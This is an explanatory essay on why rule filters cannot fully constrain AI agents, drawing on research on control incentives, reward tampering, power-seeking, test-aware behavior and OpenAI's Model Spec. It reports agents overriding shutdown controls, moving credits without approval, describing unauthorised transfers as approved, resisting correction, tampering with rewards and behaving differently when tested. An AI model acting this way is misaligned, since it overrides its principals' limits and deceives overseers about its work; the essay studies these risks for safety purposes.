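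Those were small models and simulated people, but later experiments with real people show why approval can be a bad guide. Costello and colleagues had a model with its safeguards removed argue for or against conspiracy theories. When it argued for the theories, participants rated its arguments as stronger, said they got more new information from it, and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more. A company that trained its model on these ratings would reward it for misleading people. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that several leading models gave flattering replies 50% to 70% of the time.

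Training can also make models less willing to manipulate people. Of the models Costello and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, whereas GPT-4o with its standard safeguards complied 97% of the time.

Manipulation learned this way fits poorly with definitions that require an intention to manipulate, because neither the developer nor the user has one, and people disagree about whether a model can. The philosopher Michael Klenk's definition fits better. He defines a manipulator as someone who influences people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. Training on approval rewards replies that people like, whether or not those replies give them good reasons. A filter receives a reply only after training has shaped the choice among thousands of permissible ones, and the people whose approval shaped that choice may include those responsible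 for overseeing the model.

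## An agent's influence over its own rules, overseers and training

A filter enforces whatever rules it currently holds. Suppose the small firm keeps the assistant's three rules in a settings file on the shared drive. While tidying the drive, the assistant rewrites the file and accidentally changes the payment limit from $5,000 to $50,000. The filter still works correctly, but it now allows a $20,000 payment that the manager never approved.

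A fourth rule blocking any change to the settings file would prevent this. But an agent can also affect its rules by passing on permissions, influencing the people who write the rules or approve exceptions, and producing data that later trains it or its successor.

### Permissions that actions can change

Many rules refer to a table of permissions instead of naming each file. The manager might replace her first rule with "Block any attempt to read a file unless the permissions table lets the assistant read it". She then wouldn't have to update the rule for every new file, but some of the actions she allows can change the table.

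*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models such tables as an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a person or program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, can add or remove rights and create or destroy subjects and objects.

Suppose the firm's file system has two commands. One lets a file's owner give anyone the right to share the file, and the other lets anyone with that right give anyone the right to read it. The manager gives the assistant the right to share the salary file so that it can let the accountant in each month. Later an employee asks the assistant to fix a formula in the file, so the assistant gives itself the right to read it.

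| Rights to the salary file | At the start | After the manager's grant | After the assistant's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | own | own | own |
| Assistant | none | share | share, read |
| Freelance designer | none | none | none |

The system allows both grants, and the filter then allows the assistant to read everybody's salary. One more permitted grant would let the designer read the file too.

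Here, three people each have or lack three rights to one file, so there are at most 2⁹, or 512, possible matrices, and a program can easily work out what might happen. But Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can decide, for every system and starting matrix, whether a right could ever appear in a cell that lacked it.

Their proof makes the matrix simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the next one. The rights a subject has over itself record the symbol in its square and, if the machine is reading that square, the machine's internal state. Each command carries out one step, and creating a subject extends the tape. The right that represents the final state appears exactly when the machine halts, so a program that could always predict whether that right will appear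 would solve the halting problem.

The manager's narrower question is whether one particular person could ever read one particular file. Tripunitara and Li proved in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this question is undecidable too. Some restricted systems are easier to analyse.

| Restriction | Can a program always answer? |
|---|---|
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes |
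| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
| No command removes anything | No |
| One specific system designed by Jones, Lipton and Snyder | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

The third result is in Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, and the fourth is in the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. The first restriction is too severe for ordinary use because a single operation can't both create a file and record its owner. Tripunitara and Li found that the original analysis of this case wrongly ignored deletions, and they repaired the proof.

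The second restriction doesn't cover an agent that can start other agents and give them permissions, because starting an agent creates a subject. If a firm fixes the number of accounts and files, the question becomes decidable, though the answer may take too long to compute.

The theorem limits prediction more than blocking. If the manager knows that the designer must never read the salary file, a filter can block the one grant that would allow it. But she can't always find out whether giving the assistant the sharing right today could lead to a bad grant later. Similarly, a gate can apply Ray's counting rules even though nobody can fully analyse them.

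Harrison and colleagues stress that people can still prove particular systems safe. They recommend leaving trusted subjects out of the analysis, because an owner can always give away a right, which would make every system look unsafe. The analysis should still include the assistant, since the manager wants to check its reliability.

### Control incentives

The matrix shows what an agent could change, but not whether a change would help the agent reach its objective. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies this second question using causal influence diagrams. One node represents the agent's decision, another the quantity the agent maximises (its utility), and the rest other facts about the world. Arrows show which nodes directly affect which others.

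Suppose the firm trains the assistant to maximise a weekly score. The assistant's actions affect the work, for example whether invoices go out on time. The manager learns about the work partly from the assistant's report, rates what she sees by her own standards, and enters the rating in a program that computes the score. The diagram then has four routes from the assistant's actions to its score.

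| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Actions → work → what the manager sees → rating → score | It pays the invoices on time |
| Actions → report → what the manager sees → rating → score | Its report leaves out a late payment |
| Actions → manager's standards → rating → score | It convinces her that late payments don't matter |
| Actions → scoring program → score | It changes how the program adds up the ratings |

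The firm wants the assistant to use only the first route. An agent has a control incentive over a variable X if influencing X would help it reach its objective. Everitt and colleagues define this precisely. For every optimal policy π*,

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

Here U is the utility and pa is the information available to the agent when it decides. U_{X_d} is the utility if X took the value it would have under some decision d, while the agent's actual decision still affected everything else. If the two expectations differ, the agent's influence on X matters to its objective.

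Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits a control incentive over X exactly when arrows lead from the decision through X to the utility. When such a path exists, whether there is an incentive depends on the actual quantities. The diagram doesn't show how strong any incentive is.

This definition, like the requirement about salaries, compares what happens with what would have happened. A filter that receives one proposed action therefore can't test for a control incentive. Somebody has to look for it in the design of the objective before the agent runs.

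A control incentive also differs from an intention. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would benefit from controlling a variable. An imperfect agent may never act on a control incentive, and an agent may change the variable as a side effect without having an incentive to control it.

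Everitt and colleagues apply their theorem to a system that recommends posts and maximises clicks. Posts can change a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have a control incentive over opinions. They suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would no longer increase the reward. This works only if the model accurately predicts what the original user would click, which might require training it on posts shown one at a time.

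Such a route can also run through the agent's overseers. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in having people correct its mistakes. If people can veto its plans, then whatever its goal, it can expect to achieve more when a veto is less likely. A goal of promoting human welfare doesn't remove this incentive. Suppose the goal is to maximize the total welfare of a million people, each with an equal share, and ten of them hold the veto. Even the complete loss of those ten people's welfare would lower the total by only 0.001%.

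The argument reverses for an agent that is unsure of its goal and expects its overseers to know better. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common agents with settled goals are, so the argument describes a possible incentive but does not show that current models have it.

### Designs that remove the incentive

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. The agent may tamper with the reward function, including the feedback that updates it, or with the information the function receives.

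In the main example, a simulated agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the rewards directly by stepping on certain tiles. The agent's behavior depends on its design.

| How the agent evaluates its plans | What it does |
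|---|---|
| By the rewards it will actually receive | Changes the function to reward both, then collects both |
| By its current reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current reward function, as if its later actions would follow that function too | Leaves the tiles alone, lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
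| By its best estimate of what the user wants | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |
| By the function the user would have set had the agent followed a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds |

The second design removes the agent's reason to seek easier rewards but gives it a reason to resist correction. A future in which it collects diamonds scores lower under its current reward function than one in which it keeps collecting rocks. In the third design, the agent avoids this problem by leaving the correction out of its plans.

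That result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that each reward depends on the state of the world, not on what the reward function has become. The first assumption fails if people can inspect the function, because the agent might then gain by changing it to appear more cooperative.

The fourth design requires the designer to supply a model of how the user's feedback relates to the user's wishes, and that model may be wrong about feedback the agent has influenced. The agent also has an incentive to learn more about those wishes, perhaps by questioning the user too forcefully. The fifth design may ignore a genuine correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

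Tampering with the information needs a different remedy. In another version of the grid, the agent can cover part of its camera with pictures of diamonds. One proposal is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of the camera image, since a well-informed agent's predictions would still show where the real diamonds are. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has made progress.

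Everitt and colleagues leave the work of turning these designs into practical algorithms to later research. The designs also don't ensure that the reward describes the right task. If the firm's score counts paid invoices and ignores whether they were genuine, an agent with no incentive to tamper would still have an incentive to pay false ones.

### Influence through future data

An agent can affect its training without changing the scoring program. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that change their own future inputs. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its readers more predictable. Such changes aren't always bad. A collision warning system also changes its future inputs, by preventing some of the collisions it predicts.

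Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms exploit this opportunity. In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so it should predict zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less in the next round and is easier to predict. The program can therefore reduce its later errors by making a worse prediction now.

Learners passed the test under ordinary training. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners could then fail the test badly, even though the measure of error had not changed. The selection step rewarded them for the later benefits of their predictions, whereas ordinary training had not.

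In a simulated news service, population-based training made readers' interests change earlier, faster and by more. The simulation assumed that recommendations change readers' interests, so it isn't evidence of how much real readers change. The researchers also tried moving each learner between copies of its environment, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

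Similar selection could happen at the small firm without the assistant planning it. Suppose 10% of the assistant's emails are flattering, and each quarter the firm trains the next version on the emails that customers rated highest. If a flattering email is twice as likely as a plain one to be selected, and each version copies the mix it was trained on, the odds of a flattering email double every quarter. The share rises from 10% to 18%, then 31%, then 47%, even though every email may have been acceptable by itself.

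Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whose judgement should count when a system changes people's preferences. In their example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes this and rates it −100. After the first exposure he believes in conspiracies, and rates further exposure +100. Over three steps, the ratings add up to

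−100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

If there are more than two steps, a system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. This outcome counts as a success because it has the highest total, even though Bob would have objected to it at the start.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if he already believes in conspiracy theories when training begins, the system would keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either permitted influence that people might not want or was so cautious that in many settings only inaction was acceptable.

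The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which training a model on whether it had convinced people made it more persuasive. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) raises the concern that personalised systems could gradually shift users' preferences towards those that suit the systems' own objectives.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a preference model, which scores replies during training in place of human raters. It sometimes gave higher scores to replies that could weaken a user's judgement, such as a direct answer to a question about the user's values, than to alternatives that didn't. The tendency wasn't strong, but if ratings mainly capture immediate satisfaction, training on them may do little to reduce it. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained models on simulated audiences, notes that real users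 could behave differently because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts.

### Which channels a rule can cover

A rule filter can stop an agent from changing its own rules directly, but it can only partly stop the agent from changing them through people or large amounts of data.

| Channel | A rule that covers part of it | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to the settings file | Block every change to the file | Nothing, if all writing passes through the filter |
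| Drafting rules, reports or tests | A person must approve each draft | Whether the draft omits something important |
| Wearing down an approver | Limit repeated requests | Whether a request is fair and complete |
| Shaping training records | Keep the assistant's own emails out of the training data | Its effect on customers' emails and ratings |

The second channel matters more as people delegate more of the work. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to propose better payment rules, and she adopts a draft that limits large payments but has no rule about changes to a supplier's bank details. Writing the draft was an ordinary action, and the filter will enforce the new rules as written. If the assistant also writes the tests, they may omit the same case.

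At leading AI laboratories, models now write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. When that code trains or tests later models, a similar omission could affect them, even if people approve every change.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models a reward-maximising agent that receives a bonus for claiming success. In this model, the agent always reports success unless somebody verifies the result. Su proposes giving agents more resources and authority only when their verified record justifies it. In a simulation, this policy reduced a measure of gaming from 0.333 to 0.115. But the policy also makes the record more valuable to the agent, so the checks have to be reliable.

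A history monitor can limit repeated requests. Suppose the manager has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a bad request each time she sees it, and her decisions are independent. If the assistant submits the request 35 times, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. A limit of five submissions reduces it to about 10%. The real risk may be higher if she gets tired, and the limit could also block a good request that she has misunderstood. The limit would not protect against a single misleading request, and the experiments on persuasion suggest that one message can have most of the effect of a long conversation.

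### How often agents cross such lines

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often agents take shortcuts that can help them finish a task, such as overriding a control or using another team's resources. The study tested ten models on seven office-style computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a useful shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In three tasks, the shortcut involved interfering with maintenance, cost or shutdown controls. In another, the agent could leave hidden notes for its own future sessions.

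There were 1,680 runs, with eight versions of each task and three repetitions. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Three tasks, two of them involving maintenance or shutdown controls, accounted for 73 cases. The published differences imply that 18 of the 86 cases came from the two versions that permitted the shortcut, so not every case broke a rule.

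Comparing the versions shows which conditions mattered.

| Change to the task | Change in the shortcut rate |
|---|---|
| Official procedure made impossible to complete | +15.7 percentage points |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Policy made vague | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | 0.0 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 |

Agents took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs when the official procedure was impossible to complete, and in 4 of 210 runs in the ordinary version. A filter that blocks an agent's only legitimate way to finish might create a similar situation. Agents took the shortcut less often when it became useless, which suggests that they took it partly because it was useful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

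Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most cases. The researchers reviewed the 86 runs and confirmed that in 83 the agent took a shortcut to further the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document stating the limit. In one task blocked by a shortfall of credits, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's budget without the required approval. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

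Some agents also gave misleading accounts of what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department. A manager could not have learned of the breach from that summary.

Fixed programs scored these tasks by checking the state of the computer afterwards, so rules could probably have blocked many of the shortcuts, for instance by denying the agent write access to the shutdown controls. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, shortcuts fell from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18 when the agent had an approved way to report that it was blocked. A reminder of the policy had the same effect. The tasks were short and had no real users, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents would take such shortcuts in real work.

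### Keeping rules and training out of reach

Denying an agent access to its rules, logs and training works well against direct changes. The manager can keep the settings file under an account that the assistant can't use, run the filter on a separate computer, and prevent the assistant from granting permissions. Whoever writes the rules then doesn't have to predict how the assistant might try to change the file.

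The assistant also can't affect its own later versions through its work if the firm uses a model that its supplier no longer updates, keeps no notes between sessions, and never lets anyone train on that work. A developer that retrains its models on conversations, ratings or AI-written code doesn't meet these conditions, even if no model can open the training files.

Everitt and colleagues expect isolation and encryption to become less reliable as agents become more capable, so they prefer designs that give the agent no incentive to tamper. The two approaches can work together, since a separate scoring computer protects against accidents and weak attempts at tampering, and a better objective gives the agent less reason to tamper.

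Complete separation also has drawbacks. If the firm never learns from customers' reactions, the assistant can't influence its training through them, but it also can't improve when customers have valid complaints. Judging Bob forever by his initial preferences creates a similar problem. Rules that nobody revises can also become unsuitable as the firm's work changes.

People are the hardest part to separate from the assistant's influence, since the manager can't oversee the assistant without learning what it does. But she can get some of her information elsewhere. She could compare payments with the bank's statement, have somebody else write the tests, and choose which emails to read instead of relying on the weekly report. If 20 of the week's 400 emails are misleading, a random sample of 50 has over a 90% chance of including at least one. She still has to recognise it as misleading, and months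 of the assistant's reports may have changed what she considers normal.

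## Open-ended goals and harms nobody listed

A rule filter limits which actions an agent may take but doesn't set the agent's goal. Suppose the manager of the small firm tells the assistant to cut running costs as far as it can. The assistant cancels the nightly backup service, which saves $300 a month. None of her rules mentions backups, because nobody had a reason to cancel them before. A request to pay the printer's invoice wouldn't have caused this problem, since there are few ways to pay an invoice and nothing to gain by doing more than that.

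Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe the same problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot rewarded for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase that stands on the fastest route. An objective that mentions only the box gives no value to anything else in the room. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would then have to do the same for every other object the robot might damage.

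### Choosing among permitted plans

Suppose the assistant could follow any of 1,000 plans for cutting costs, and 50 of them are harmful. The filter blocks 45 of the harmful plans and none of the others, which leaves 955 plans, five of them harmful. If the assistant picked a permitted plan at random, it would pick a harmful one about 0.5% of the time, compared with 5% without the filter.

But the manager asked for the largest saving. If the harmful plans save the most, the assistant will always pick a harmful one, even if the filter blocks 90% of them, because it looks for the best plan left. To prevent this, the filter would have to block all 50.

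It is reasonable to assume that harmful plans tend to score well when the score leaves out whatever they damage, because an assistant has more ways to save money if it can ignore backups and suppliers' patience. If the manager's target subtracted the expected cost of lost files, cancelling the backups would rank lower. Many other harmful plans score badly anyway. For example, deleting the ledger saves nothing, so an assistant looking for savings has no reason to do it.

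If harm were unrelated to savings, the best permitted plan would have about a 0.5% chance of being harmful. If the five harmful plans were scattered at random among the 20 best, the chance would be 25%. If a harmless plan saved more than any of the five, the chance would be zero.

The example also assumes that the assistant considers every plan. Suppose instead that it picks the best plan from a random sample of the permitted ones. If the five harmful plans still save the most, the risk of choosing a harmful one depends on how many plans it compares.

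| Permitted plans compared | Chance of choosing a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 500 | 98% |
| 955 | 100% |

The same filter therefore protects the firm less as the agent gets better at searching.

One response is to deliberately limit the search. *Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposes an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of plans instead of taking the very best. If the assistant picked from the top fifth, it would choose among 191 plans, including the five harmful ones, so the chance of picking a harmful plan would be 2.6%. In general, picking from the top fraction q makes harm at most 1/q times as likely as picking from all the plans. The firm gives up some savings, and somebody has to supply a set in which most plans are harmless. Over 100 independent choices, the chance of picking at least one harmful plan grows to about 93%.

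### The nearest unblocked strategy

The manager will presumably notice the missing backups and write a rule against cancelling them. The agent may then switch to the "nearest unblocked strategy", a term coined by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's article of that name explains that if an agent ranks plan X highest and its designers penalise X, the agent's next choice may be the plan most similar to X that escapes the penalty.

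The article imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. Its programmers discover that it plans to give people heroin, so they penalise that. It then plans to use cocaine, and when they penalise every prohibited drug, it considers inventing a new one. They forbid it to drug anyone, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, and then to pay people to do it. When they block both plans, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin. They penalise that too, and the AI goes back to harmless chores. Later, when it has become more capable, it finds a way to make human brains produce opiates. The AI had behaved harmlessly because its abilities were limited, so that period was not evidence that the list of penalties was complete.

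These penalties are part of the AI's objective, so a large enough benefit could outweigh them, whereas no benefit can outweigh a filter's refusal. But neither a penalty nor a refusal lowers the score of a similar plan that it doesn't cover. If the manager blocks the cancellation, the assistant can move the firm to the cheapest backup tier, which keeps files for one day. If she blocks that too, the assistant can let the subscription lapse at the end of the year, which involves no action for the filter to block.

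Arbital lists three conditions for the problem. The agent has to search for plans that meet some criterion, so that blocking one plan leaves others. The range of possible plans has to be too large for anybody to check every plan similar to a forbidden one, which isn't true of tic-tac-toe. The designers also have to be unable to specify exactly what they want. Chess doesn't meet this last condition, because a program can recognise a win even though nobody can list all the good moves, so its programmers don't need an endless series of patches. Businesses meet the conditions, and often respond to a new law with a close variant of the old practice that barely satisfies the wording.

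In a comment on the article, a reader named Paul agrees that patching such a goal is hopeless and therefore expects sensible designers to build something else, such as systems that don't maximise any explicitly defined goal. The reply is that these systems will probably also end up searching a rich set of plans for the best one. Today's language-model agents don't clearly settle the matter, because they don't rank every possible plan, but training that rewards them for completing tasks reinforces whatever works. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. This is evidence that agents sometimes break through limits to reach a goal, but not that they are maximisers in the article's sense.

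Arbital recommends an allowlist, which limits the AI to strategies that people have approved. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, describes a similar device, a "deontological governor" that lets an action through only if it belongs to a permitted set. Such a filter blocks unfamiliar plans by default, so nobody has to think of them in advance.

The protection depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. "Pay an invoice from the approved list" leaves little room for invention, but "send an email" or "run a command" allows the full range of plans again. Somebody also has to work out which actions lead to harm, as the designer of a shield does. If the permitted actions include building other agents, the limits on judging a program by its code apply to the governor. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to run behind the same governor, which restricts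 the kinds of successor an agent can build.

The manager could also set a narrow task with an end point. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Before booking a business trip to London, a model should propose precise limits, such as a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It should then stay within them even if exceeding them would help the user. Once the model has booked the trip, it gains nothing by taking a clever further step.

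An end point doesn't help if the agent tries to be as certain as possible of reaching it. An assistant that wants to be sure the printer has been paid could keep checking all night or pay twice, so the manager has to limit its effort as well. Narrow tasks can also add up to an open-ended one. If a second agent chooses the assistant's tasks to save as much money as possible, the search for savings continues after each task ends. The manager could avoid this by asking for a list of ten possible savings and choosing among them herself, as long as the list includes what the firm would give up for each one.

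### Keeping options open

Some means are useful for many different ends, so there is reason to expect certain harms even when nobody knows an agent's goal. Suppose an agent that cares only about its final state must choose between two branches. The left branch leads to being switched off, and the right branch leads to a choice of three other final states. If the agent values no two of the four states equally, there are 24 ways it could rank them, and in 18 of them the best state is on the right. If every ranking counts equally, the agent goes right in 75% of cases. With 99 final states on the right, it would go right in 99% of cases.

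Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, for environments with similar symmetry. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) interprets it as being about preserving options, because an agent with more options can achieve more under many objectives. "Power" in this sense can be harmless, like the power a firm has when it keeps some cash in reserve.

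Critics have several objections to using the theorem as a forecast. It counts goals as if every reshuffling were equally likely, but developers don't choose goals at random, and training may favour some over others. It also concerns agents that choose optimally, which trained models often don't. Finally, the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. If being switched off at nine, ten or eleven o'clock counts as three different final states, the count is the same for both branches of the fork above.

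In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined the broader claim and found that, even when their desires are chosen at random, rational agents have some bias towards choices that leave them more choices later, and towards keeping their present desires. Gallow found no similar bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement, and concluded that the biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligent AI would probably cause a catastrophe. Fourie notes that empirical evidence about such goals is also limited. The theorem is a reason to look for this tendency in agents, but it doesn't show how strong the tendency will be in any particular agent.

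A filter can block some obvious ways of gaining options, such as copying passwords or granting oneself permissions, but others look like ordinary prudence. The assistant might keep $10,000 in the account because wages are due or because it wants money for its own plans, and the action and the bank balance would be the same in both cases.

### Reading a goal from behavior

Even a checker that sees the whole trace cannot always tell which goal the assistant has. Suppose that over a month the assistant asks for access to the bank statements, the supplier contracts and the staff calendar, and does useful work with each. Its goal may be to pay bills accurately or to become too hard to replace. Either goal would lead it to make the same requests. A goal that values all outcomes equally fits every trace, because nothing the assistant does could conflict with it.

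We can distinguish two goals only by observing the assistant in a situation where they would lead to different actions, such as when the manager wants to take its access away. "Does not pursue power" is therefore largely a claim about what the agent would do in situations that haven't occurred. Like a hyperproperty, it concerns more than a single run, and nobody has a list of the runs it covers.

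Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this argument to safety testing. Let θ be a hypothesis about what the agent is trying to do, and let π_θ(a | h, z) be the probability that it takes action a after history h, given a signal z that may indicate whether it is being tested. Suppose that for two hypotheses θ and θ′,

π_θ(a | h, z) = π_θ′(a | h, z)

for every action, history and signal that can occur in the tests. The probability of a test run is a product of these terms and of the probabilities of what the tester does. All the factors are the same under both hypotheses, so every possible set of results is equally likely under both. Repeating the same tests can't separate them. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability.

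The theorem assumes that two hypotheses agree throughout the tests and differ elsewhere, so its assumptions already contain most of its conclusion. It shows what follows if such a pair exists, but not how often trained models behave well in tests and badly outside them.

Santos-Grueiro simulated two agents crossing a grid with deadly lava to illustrate how large the difference could be. The safe route always has visible guardrails in the test layouts, but has them only half the time in the other layouts. One agent avoids lava everywhere. The other has the goal of taking as few steps as possible and follows the safe route only when it detects guardrails. Each agent ran 100,000 times in each setting.

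| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when guardrails are missing | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer "refuse" when its instructions announced a test and "comply" when they announced real use. It gave the intended answer to every new prompt when the instructions kept their original wording, but in only 459 of 2,880 cases when they were reworded. In most of the reworded cases it gave neither answer, and when it did give one, it was nearly always "refuse". The trained behavior depended on particular phrases, so a tester who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong. The experiment shows that a language model can behave differently in tests and in real use, but not how common this is, because Santos-Grueiro trained the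 behavior deliberately.

The paper also gives a limit on how far behavior in tests can differ from behavior in use:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the total variation distance between the agent's actions in the two settings, and I measures how much the agent's observations reveal about which setting it is in. If they reveal nothing, I is zero and the agent must behave the same way in both. If I is 0.02 in natural units, the probability of any given action can differ by at most 20 percentage points. Developers can therefore make tests more informative by designing them to resemble ordinary use. But the limit applies to averages, so an agent can stay well within it while behaving differently in one real situation in a million, possibly one where somebody tries to switch it off.

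A filter can still block a particular action. Santos-Grueiro notes that the theorem limits what testers can infer from behavior, not what they can enforce. A rule against copying passwords works whether the assistant is copying them for a backup or for its own use, so such rules are worth keeping when nobody can be sure of an agent's goals.

### Contracts with gaps

Employers can't read their employees' goals either, and no employment contract lists everything an employee must not do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI system's objective to such a contract. In the paper's version of the robot and vase example, a person hired to carry boxes would walk around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, because law and custom supply the missing terms. The robot has only the reward its designer wrote down. The paper proposes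 research on AI that can fill the gaps as people do, by predicting what the surrounding community would expect.

Contract economics also suggests a reason not to push an agent too hard. If an employer pays generously for the part of a job that is easy to measure, employees neglect the rest, so a weaker incentive may produce better work overall. For the assistant, that might mean asking it to find $500 of monthly savings instead of as much as possible.

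Lawyers make a related distinction between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, contrasts a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers set the 55 mph limit in advance, while a court decides what counts as excessive after somebody has driven. Rules take more effort to write than standards but less to apply. If the manager needs two hours to write a good rule and five minutes to judge a case herself, the rule saves her time only after 24 similar cases, so a standard takes less effort for something that happens once a year.

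A rule filter can enforce "no payment above $5,000 without approval", but "cancel nothing the firm reasonably needs" is what lawyers call a standard, so someone or something has to judge what is reasonable in each case. A court can make that judgement afterwards and award damages, and the prospect of damages makes people careful beforehand. The comparison with law is imperfect, though, because if an assistant cancels the firm's backups and a disk then fails, a correct judgement afterwards won't restore the files.

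### Judgement where instructions run out

The remaining proposal is to put the standards into the model itself. OpenAI already combined rules with judgement before it last revised its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, mostly prohibitions that users and developers can't override, from defaults that they can change. For harder cases, it gives the model considerations to weigh. To control side effects, for example, the model should prefer reversible steps and keep its actions in proportion to the task.

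OpenAI also explains why it doesn't simply tell a capable model to be helpful and safe. People disagree about what those words mean, and greater intelligence doesn't settle which values should give way when they conflict. Without more specific rules, the model would make all those decisions itself, and the public would have nothing definite to criticise. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law for situations its drafters didn't foresee.

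The 29 October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec leaves more to the model's judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human oversight. The Spec now follows five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that another value, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms. These norms are much like the terms that custom adds to an employment contract.

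Some of the new examples involve plans that a list of forbidden actions would miss. In one that Clubic describes, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. Inventing a death in the family might well be the most effective plan left, but the model should admit that it has failed and ask whether the user wants to pay. In another, a model may pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000 without asking. It should still stop if there is a problem with the bank details, even though a filter that checks only the amount would allow the payment.

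Too much judgement is also a problem, because the manager loses control of an assistant that may depart from her words whenever it thinks it knows better. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage that rejects both literal obedience and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to the user. It should also state any assumption it relies on. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model comparing job offers, which may use a preference for predictable hours that the user mentioned earlier, provided the user can correct it. By the same standard, the assistant should have told the manager that saving $300 meant giving up the backups, and asked her whether to go ahead.

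Mowshowitz also reports a new instruction not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which directly addresses the case of the AI that paid people to hand out heroin. Less reassuringly, the principle about controlling side effects has moved from the highest level of authority to a level that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets this change, and also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

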